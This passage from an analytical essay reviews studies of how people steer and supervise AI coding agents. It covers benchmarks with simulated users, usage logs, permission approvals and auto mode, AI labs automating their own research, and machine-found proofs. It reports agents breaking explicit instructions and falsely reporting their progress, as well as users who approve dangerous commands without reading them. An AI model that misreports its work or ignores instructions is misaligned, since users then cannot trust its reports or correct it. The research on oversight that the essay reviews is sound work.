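The timing of the requirements may matter less than SWE-INTERACT suggests. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a more helpful simulated user, who handed over the requirements when asked and needed about half as many messages. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user, far below the 50.7% it solved with the original specification. Perhaps the simulated user left out details when it paraphrased the specification, which would fit ICAE-Bench's finding that a coherent document works better than a collection of separate answers.

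*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested timing more directly in November. It gave 100 existing coding tasks to simulated users with particular needs, such as a student who wants an explanation or a shop owner who can't install software. An agent has to complete the task and meet up to three of these extra requirements. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 48% at its highest reasoning setting, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored about 40%.

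The researchers then varied when the agent, running the small model GPT-6 Luna, learned of the extra requirements. Luna succeeded on 45% of the tasks without them, 20% when it got them all in the first message, and 19% when they emerged during the session. Knowing the requirements earlier barely helped, so the difficulty lay in meeting them. The drop from 45% partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks, because they looked for ones that Luna solved normally but failed with the additions. That choice doesn't explain why timing made so little difference.

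In one case, an agent failed despite a clear instruction. A simulated shop owner wanted a fix that could be undone. The agent wrote the fix and a script to reverse it, then tested the script. The script worked, but the fix was missing from the project when the session ended. The owner could have caught this by opening the program once, but a longer brief probably wouldn't have prevented it.

If the treasurer has an hour to spend on her specification, she should probably use part of it to prepare examples. The agent could test its work against two of last year's bank files and the totals she worked out by hand. If the files contain two identical card payments on the same day, the totals would also show how she treats duplicates.

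### How far a simulated user can stand for a real one

All these results depend on language models playing people. To test how convincing their simulator was, Wu and colleagues at Meta showed four people pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements (95% interval 40.5 to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, which is within that interval, so the judges could not reliably tell the sessions apart.

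This shows that the simulated messages read like real ones, but by the researchers' own measure, they conveyed only about 73% of what the original users had asked for. This share was similar for all seven models, so the comparison between them is fair, but an agent may have faced an easier or harder task than the original agent did.

The choice of simulator may also affect the scores. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. With 75 tasks, this gap could be luck, but the two simulators clearly behaved differently. GPT-5.5 inspected the agent's files over four times as often and gave more detailed criticism. Simulators can also waste an agent's time, as in one PersonaCodeBench session where the simulated user saw an empty list of changes and asked three times for proof of work the agent had already finished.

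Real users are less consistent than most simulated ones. For UserSWE, Wu and colleagues at Tencent analysed sessions with one of the company's coding assistants. In the 13,530 sessions that changed code, only 19% of users began with a clear description of the problem and the right idea of its cause. Users kept this up for five turns in a row in under 1% of sessions, partly because few sessions lasted that long. When the researchers replaced an ideal user with one who varied realistically, Astra needed 2.9 turns per task instead of 2.5. Two of the other three agents tested also needed more turns, but Kimi K3 needed slightly fewer. Vagueness seems to slow these agents somewhat, but usually doesn't stop them from completing the task.

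Weaker agents may do more damage when a request is vague. In a small pilot, *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on fixing a bug in an astronomy library. With the full description, the agent changed one line. With a vague simulated user, it fixed the bug but also rewrote other code, and ten previously passing tests failed. This was a single run, and across 11 tasks the agent did only slightly worse with the vague user than in the other setups.

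Most simulated users can only send messages, while real users also edit the code. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* that users had changed the project's files in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. They tested a deliberately bad case, in which the simulated user makes a plausible but wrong edit where the agent is working and sends a message such as a request to keep it. This lowered the average success rate across nine models by 7.7 percentage points. The rate fell by less than two points each for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and by 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder. In 63% of the failed runs, the user's mistake was still in the code at the end.

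## What records of real use show about steering

Two sets of records are now large enough to show how users steer agents in ordinary work. One contains sessions that open-source programmers have made public, and the other contains usage logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These users chose their own ways of working, so differences in results between groups of sessions may come from the people or their projects rather than how they steered the agent.

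### How much of the agents' code people kept

The SWE-chat dataset, which supplied many of the recordings behind SWE-Together, comes from programmers who install a free logging tool from the company Entire. The tool links each session to the resulting commits (changes saved to a project's permanent history) and records whether a person or the agent wrote each line. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed the September version, which has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and over 700 public repositories, and divided the sessions by who wrote the committed code.

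| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Median agent cost per 100 lines | Median session time per 100 lines | Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 25.0% | $1.33 | 7.6 min | 0.12 |
| People and agent | 33.9% | $0.92 | 5.5 min | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 41.1% | $2.71 | 10.7 min | 0.47 |

When people wrote all the code themselves, they used the agent to explain code, find bugs or manage versions. The researchers call it vibe coding when the agent writes virtually all the code. Such sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months.

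Only 59% of the lines agents produced ended up in a commit. People deleted about 30%, and agents replaced most of the rest themselves, typically after a complaint. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code had not come back in any form. Some deleted code may still have been useful, such as a script written only to find a bug. But the collection leaves out sessions in which somebody abandoned the agent's work entirely, because those produce no commit, so the true share is probably lower than 59%.

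The figure was 44% in the first release, in April. Agents may have improved since then, but the collection also changed. It now covers more than three times as many repositories, and Claude Code's share of the sessions has fallen from 85% to 69%.

Baumann and colleagues' cost figures don't show that sharing the writing with an agent is cheaper than vibe coding. They report 2.7 cents per committed line for vibe coding and 0.9 cents when people and agents shared the writing, and suggest that the push towards full autonomy may therefore be counterproductive. But they divide the agent's cost by all committed lines, including those a person typed, and don't count the person's time. If agents wrote a third of the lines in a typical shared session, each of those lines would also cost about 2.7 cents.

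To get the security figures, the researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, before and after every commit and counted the new findings. Vibe coding introduced about one finding per 2,100 lines, while people working without agent-written code introduced one per 8,300. In one example, an agent inserted text from outside the program directly into a shell command, so anyone who controlled the text could run their own commands.

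This fourfold difference is a reason to check agents' code for security flaws, but it may exaggerate how much less safe that code is. A third of all the findings concern build and test scripts that load an outside component by a label its owner can later attach to different code. The rate for all commits is 0.13 per 1,000 lines, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits contain at most about 6% of the lines. The other commits must therefore be far larger on average, which is odd. Some may include generated or copied files, which would lower their rate. People may also choose vibe coding for projects more exposed to such flaws.

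All these results come from sessions contributed by volunteers who adopted a new tool early and work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Agents may have more or less trouble with companies' private code.

### What people object to

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent on 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished on about 46%. The combined rate, about half of all turns, was about the same in vibe coding as in the other modes, so people who let the agent write everything still checked some of its work.

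Most sessions nevertheless went reasonably well. A model that read the transcripts gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The average score was 73, though it would be 59 if a further 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

The pushback rate of one half may overstate how often agents made mistakes, because the language model that labelled the messages was instructed to count a user's change of plan as a correction. On a test set of 100 messages, its labels for whether a message was pushback matched the researchers' labels 79% of the time. The pushback rate also depends heavily on the task. It reached 74% for work on user interfaces, perhaps because users can see at a glance that a page looks wrong.

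Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined SWE-chat's first release with a larger public collection to get 20,574 sessions. They then used a model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for instance by asking for confirmation after the user had told it not to. In 27%, it had misread the request, as when a user wanted numbered pages and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. In 18%, it had written faulty code. An episode could fall into more than one of these categories.

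Users complained more often about agents not doing what they were asked than about incorrect code. The overall rate of such episodes fell over time, but a growing share involved agents violating instructions or falsely reporting their progress. About 90% of the episodes wasted the user's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution needed an explicit correction from the user. Only about 9% of all episodes had a visible resolution. The 91% figure doesn't measure how often agents correct their own mistakes, because an episode counted only if a user had objected, which excludes mistakes the agent fixed before anyone complained.

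Some of this steering is repetitive. The 12 experienced users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reported repeating similar corrections because the agent didn't carry what they had taught it into later conversations. Other steering helps people work out what they want. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a Stanford laboratory's study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, which found that friction was often productive because seeing a first attempt led people to clarify their request. That study covered ordinary chats, but the same probably applies to the treasurer, who might not think about identical card payments until she sees a total that looks wrong.

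### Turn lengths, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on a much broader group of Claude Code users. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September, but then became somewhat shorter. In SWE-chat, the median was about 20 seconds and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 55 minutes.

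A long turn may contain little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on records of companies' use of Claude Code, describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automatic checks to finish. It describes another that did nothing except check something every ten minutes, and produced no output.

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, though users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

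Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving every step to letting the agent run and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions might also rise because an agent that never stops for approval gives its user more occasions to interrupt, or because experienced users attempt harder tasks. The most experienced users were also unusual. The study included only people who had signed up after 19 September, so they needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. The figures show that many people who stop approving each step keep watching, but they don't show whether those people notice what matters.

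Claude sorted samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
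| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A better specification might have prevented some of the stops over vague requests and choices between approaches, but not those over a missing password. At least 14% of the interruptions happened because the person had enough help or wanted to take over, and so were not complaints.

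Later figures suggest that people had largely stopped reading the requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. In SWE-chat, users also stepped in disproportionately often at plans. Claude Code's presentation of a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 15% of interruptions.

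Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. People may take more care with their own projects than in a test, but the decline suggests that frequent requests make them less attentive.

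Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Approving an action well is also hard because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, a developer has to judge both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task.

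In August, Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automatic check, called auto mode, as the default for its individual and Team plans. A separate model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It caught 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that this was better than constant requests but noted that it still missed 11%, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. The rate of auto-approval is also now a poor measure of how far users trust the agent, because new users get automatic checking without choosing it.

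### Who makes the decisions, and who succeeds

Few people delegate the whole project, even when they let the agent act freely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). A typical session had about four turns, and each message from the user led to around ten actions.

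Claude also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, from novice to expert. The rating measures knowledge of the task's field, not programming skill. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. The treasurer might also count as an expert if she knows how her accounts work.

Anthropic then compared outcomes across similar sessions, matched by factors such as the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their goal and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33%. Many of the other sessions simply lacked hard evidence. Novices achieved at least partial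 success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91 to 92% for the higher-rated users.

The gap between novices and everyone else was largest in sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, and everyone else in 5 to 7%. Having a software job mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

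A model inferred both these ratings and the outcomes from the same transcript, so the two are not fully independent. A user who asks for the right checks looks more expert, and when those checks pass, they count as evidence of success. This overlap may inflate the gap in verified success, but it is less likely to explain why novices also did worse on the looser measure.

A typical message from an expert also led to more work, with 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared to five actions and 600 words for a novice. Knowing the field therefore seems to help people delegate larger pieces of work as well as correct mistakes. Most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level, and deep expertise added little more.

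### Why the sources disagree about questions

The two sets of records seem to conflict on how often agents ask for clarification. Anthropic reported that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked on only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it, and noted the difference.

They most likely counted different things. SWE-chat's count seems to rely on AskUserQuestion, a Claude Code tool that shows the user a question with a set of possible answers. The paper illustrates a request for clarification with a use of this tool. The whole collection contains 8,601 uses and about 229,000 prompts, or roughly four uses per 100 prompts, which is close to the reported rate. This method would miss a question that the agent wrote as ordinary text at the end of its turn, such as "Which bank puts the month first?"

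Anthropic had a model read the turns and decide why Claude had stopped, so its count could include questions in ordinary text. Claude's reasons for stopping also include requests for passwords and test results, not all of which show uncertainty about what the user wants. A model may also find too many such reasons. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer about every conversation when a question requires one, even if the conversation offers little evidence.

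How often agents ask questions also depends on the task. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions on 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but on 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Anthropic found that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A collection with harder tasks would therefore contain more questions.

The two sources are much closer on interruptions, which are easier to recognise in a log. SWE-chat's rate was 4.5%, and Anthropic's ranged from 5% to 9% depending on the user's experience. This supports the view that they differ mainly in what they count as a question. Since SWE-chat is public, somebody could test this by counting the questions agents wrote as ordinary text.

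Even an agreed count of how often agents ask questions would not show whether they ask at the right time. An agent could ask about every file name, then guess the rule for duplicates and get the accounts wrong despite its high rate of questions.

### Whether agents could have more freedom

In February, Anthropic argued that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence was that the longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when a new model came out, which suggests that something other than the models' ability was limiting their length. The rest came from Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

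The staff figures show that less intervention can accompany better results, but they don't show that people had been intervening too much. Anthropic released stronger models during those months, so employees may have had less to correct. The evidence on turn lengths is also mixed. Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range.

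Anthropic also compared its longest turns, about 42 minutes at the time, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledged that run length and task length are not directly comparable. The two figures may even represent the same amount of work, since an agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Most turns are much shorter, but many requests are small, and the most common specific request in SWE-chat was to explain existing code.

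The rival explanation is that people hold back because agents still need them. The frequent pushback, discarded code and rejected plans support this, as do the worries of experienced users. Of 21 such users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. An agent that works longer without supervision could make both problems worse.

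But people's caution doesn't always follow the risk. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers allowed varied much more between developers than between activities. We would expect the opposite if people were mainly responding to the risks of each activity, although some developers may work on riskier projects. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were also more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

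Anthropic's case is stronger for some kinds of freedom than for others. People could probably stop approving individual commands without losing much protection, since they already approve nearly all of them. Many actions also do little lasting harm, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, were irreversible. Those few actions still need a safeguard, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that approval by a tired user is a poor safeguard.

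The records give much less support for letting agents decide what to build or when it is finished. People still make most of the planning decisions, and they reject agents' plans far more often than their commands. That doesn't prove every correction was necessary, because nobody knows how the same sessions would have ended if the user had not stepped in. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning users to steer as usual or wait until the agent finished, then having reviewers judge the results without knowing which group they came from.

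Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Most wanted agents to complete their work reliably, but more than half of the responses also asked for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of what they are doing, or a way to undo it. The treasurer could meet most of these requests today, without waiting for better models, by giving the agent a copy of her bank files and a single folder to write in.

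## AI developers' own engineering and research

AI companies have the strongest agents, staff who know how to use them, and good reason to automate their own work, so if anyone can hand over whole projects to them, these companies should be able to.

### What Google's 88% counts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assessed how far AI had automated AI research and development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration, and concluded that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

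These figures are compatible because one measures who wrote the code and the other measures who took part in each change. For example, if an engineer tells an agent to reuse an existing function and the agent then writes all 200 lines of the change, AI has written all the code, but a person has still steered it. The 88% can therefore include anything from changes where a person gave a one-line hint to changes that a person mostly wrote.

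Approving a change probably doesn't count as contributing. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI now generates three-quarters of new code across Google, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that developers then review it. If review counted, the share of changes with a human contribution would be close to 100%. Agents probably wrote the other 12% without direction, though a person may still have approved them. These changes could amount to much less than 12% of the engineering work if agents mostly handle small changes alone.

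Faster coding can also leave a project almost as slow as before. If writing code takes a share f of a project's time, and agents make it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f / s)

If work that took 30% of a project's time is done 10 times as fast, the whole project runs 1.37 times as fast. But if reviewing and integrating the extra code adds 20% of the original project time, the project runs only 1.08 times as fast. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes the bottleneck moving from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Research projects may also have to wait for experiments to run, no matter how quickly the code is written.

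At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster release schedule. Google released four versions of Gemini 4, including Argon, between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said people would keep oversight of it.

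This is hard to reconcile with the October report. According to Decrypt, Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment. The two accounts could both be right if further progress is getting harder and AI's help is offsetting the added difficulty. The trend would then look steady even though AI was contributing a lot. Kavukcuoglu's description also fits more modest help, such as tuning settings and finding bugs. The report seems the better guide to the overall pace because it rests on a measured trend, though a company has some incentive to understate acceleration in a safety report, and its chief to overstate it in an interview.

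Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and its staff were intervening less often per session by late 2025. But code volume can be a poor measure of what agents can accomplish, as Cursor's bloated browser shows. Humans also still select the research goals, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026).

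### A product with no hand-written code

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes in detail what engineers did on a software product whose code no person was allowed to write. The team started the product in late August 2025, and OpenAI's Codex agents wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and the tools for running it. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers.

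The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 changes, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The million lines work out to about 670 per change, or 2,300 per engineer per day, which is far too much to read carefully alongside other work. The team made human review optional. An engineer describes a task, and the agent writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until the reviewing agents approve it.

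Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The reported pace implies about 430 working days across the team, so by that estimate the project would have taken about 4,300 days without agents, or nearly 20 years of one person's work. But nobody built a version by hand for comparison, and programmers working without agents might have met the same needs with much less code.

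Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and a clear structure to work in. When an agent failed, the engineers worked out what it was missing and had Codex build it, rather than fixing the code themselves or telling the agent to try harder. For example, the product was soon changing faster than people could test it, so the team gave each agent its own running copy of the application, a browser it could operate, and access to logs and timing data. An engineer could then ask for the program to start in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent could measure whether it did.

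By February, an agent given a bug report could reproduce the bug, record a video of it, write a fix, record a second video showing that the fix worked, and merge the change. It called on a person only when the task required judgment. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, many of them while the engineers slept.

The team first wrote its guidance for the agents as one long instruction file. The file left less room for the task in the model's context window and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. Anything the agents need to know has to be in the repository, because they can't see decisions engineers make in chat threads. Automatic checks confirm that the documents are up to date and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for any that no longer match the code.

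The team turned its most important rules into linters, programs that check source code for violations. Each part of the product has six layers, from basic data definitions to the user interface, and only certain layers may depend on one another. If an agent writes code that breaks this rule, the linter rejects it with an error message that explains the fix. The agent therefore gets the instruction when it needs it and doesn't have to remember it from a manual. Other linters limit file size and enforce naming conventions. Lopopolo notes that companies usually postpone such a strict structure until they have hundreds of engineers.

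When a reviewer objects to something or a user reports a bug, the team adds a rule to the documentation or writes an automatic check. This takes less work than FrontierCode's way of recording human standards, which took maintainers over 40 hours per task, because the team writes down an objection only once it has come up. A linter could forbid any code outside LOG_WARNING from writing warnings to standard error. But somebody would first have to notice the fault that Claude Opus 4.8 kept making, which is harder when nobody has to read the changes.

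Agents also spread bad patterns by copying them from existing code. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down general principles, such as using shared code instead of rewriting the same function, and set agents to look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

The engineers still decide what to build first, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and check the outcome. They let changes through with few compulsory checks, reasoning that agents can correct mistakes easily, while waiting for a person delays the work. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible if agents produced fewer changes. But the harm a mistake could do matters at least as much as the number of changes, and the same policy would be reckless in a payment system.

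All this evidence comes from OpenAI's own team, and OpenAI sells Codex. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results would carry over to a project without similar investment, and doesn't know whether a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it. This fairly describes the work of OpenAI's engineers, who stopped writing code but still decided what counted as good code.

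### Choosing the next experiment

A research project may start from a written question, but somebody has to decide which experiment to run, what the result means and what to try next. Most tests of agents on research tasks measure these decisions together with programming skill, so an agent with good ideas can fail because its code crashes, and an agent that programs well can make up for poor ideas by trying many of them.

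*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from implementing them. The model being tested acts as the Researcher and writes no code. It gets a fixed research problem and proposes an experiment. A second agent, the Coder, implements and runs the experiment and reports the results, and the Researcher decides what to do next. The Coder is the same for every model tested, so one model can't beat another by being the better programmer.

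The tasks are private, but an invented example shows how the roles work. Suppose the task is to make a small language model more accurate with a limited amount of computing. The Researcher asks for two training runs with different data, and the Coder reports that the second did slightly better. A good Researcher might repeat both runs at a small size to check whether the difference was chance before using more computing, while a poor one might commit all the remaining computing to the second set of data. The Coder would provide working code in either case, but the poor Researcher would waste far more computing.

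Jaffe and Sherburn score this ability by how much computing the Researcher's experiments use:

experimental taste = computing the expert used / computing the model used, to reach the same score

A model has a taste of 2 if it matches the expert's score with half the computing. On the benchmark's eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so it would need about 10 hours of experiments to match 23 hours of the expert's. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best models would have matched the efficiency of the experts' best attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5 came out.

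Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, about three per task, and compared the model with the best attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 therefore did better than the best of about three people on each problem, not the best of 24. The best of three people picked at random from a large group ranks, on average, at about the 75th percentile, so a laboratory's leading specialist on a problem might do considerably better.

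The ratio also measures savings in computing, not the overall speed of research. Those savings matter most when a laboratory has more ideas than it has the computing to test, and less when people are waiting for data or have chosen a poor question. Jaffe and Sherburn include the choice of interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but TasteVal supplies the problem and tests only how experiments are designed and interpreted.

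Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5's score is about 50 to 70%, so the model did worse than the researchers and may have done little better than guessing.

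Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether models could propose research of their own. They gave six models the literature in four fields as of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with research published in those fields in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind in their concrete approaches.

Both benchmarks use human researchers as the standard, which may understate the models' ability. IdeaTaste would count a proposal as a miss even if it were better than anything the field published in 2026, and experienced researchers can all undervalue the same idea. TasteVal avoids this problem because a Researcher can beat the experts by getting the same result with less computing. Nobody has an equally direct way to score the choice of a question, since a question's value may take years to become clear.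 For now, the evidence supports letting an agent plan the experiments for a given research question, but not letting it choose the question.

### Mathematics, where the goal can be exact

A mathematical conjecture can completely specify, in one sentence, what a proof must establish. A valid proof covers every case, unlike a test suite, which checks only the inputs someone chose.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them with almost no human guidance.

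A 9% success rate would make most agents useless, but in mathematics a single success can be worth having even if every other attempt fails. The difficulty is identifying the successes. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes an earlier Google DeepMind system, Aletheia, which solved a few of the 700 open problems it was tested on but got most of its answers wrong. If mathematicians have to read every wrong answer to find the few right ones, the agent may take more of their time than it saves.

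A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). These withdrawals, about 0.4% of the total, reflect only mistakes found within a day, so they don't give the overall error rate. Readers can easily miss a wrong sign in a long proof.

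A mathematician or an AI agent writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If one step fails, the program rejects the proof, however convincing the rest is. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. That left roughly 400 manuscripts for people to check by reading, unless somebody translated them into Lean.

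The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much reading a proof checker such as Lean can save. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks (November 2026).

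In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach, even with the checker in place, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Checking each step can show whether a completed approach works, but not which of many unfinished ones deserves another week of work. Alpöge made some of those choices, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof without them.

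Somebody also has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. One old problem is to find a rectangular box whose edges, face diagonals and longest inner diagonal are all whole numbers. If the formal version doesn't require the edges to be longer than zero, a flat rectangle with edges of 3, 4 and 0 counts as a solution, because its diagonals are all 3, 4 or 5. Lean would correctly accept this as a proof of the formal statement, though it doesn't solve the original problem.

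The Riemann hypothesis is relatively safe from such mistakes because its statement is short and mathematicians have studied it for over a century. It says that the zeta function, apart from its well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, is zero only at points whose real part is one half. A reviewer has to read only a tiny fraction of the 17 million lines, namely that statement in Lean and the definitions it relies on, such as that of the zeta function. The reviewer also has to check that the proof's assumptions are acceptable, and Lean can list them automatically.

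Partial progress needs more human judgment. If an agent can't prove a conjecture, it may prove a weaker statement that it chose itself. The checker can confirm that this statement is true, but a mathematician still has to decide whether it is new and whether it helps solve the original problem.

Programmers can also use Lean to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. For the treasurer's tool, such a proof would rule out rare errors that her friend's thirty files might not reveal. But she would first have to define a duplicate payment exactly. If her definition counted two genuine purchases as duplicates, a program proven to meet it would always delete the second.

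## Paid freelance projects and office work

No program can confirm that an engagement ring is well designed or that an advertisement looks professional, the way a proof checker can confirm a theorem. People who commission this kind of work have to judge it themselves, which makes it a harder test of delegation than software with an exact specification.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the benchmark with Scale AI. Most of its 240 projects are past jobs from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. For each project, the professional who did the work supplied the brief, the files needed and the finished result, and usually reported the time and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A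 few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

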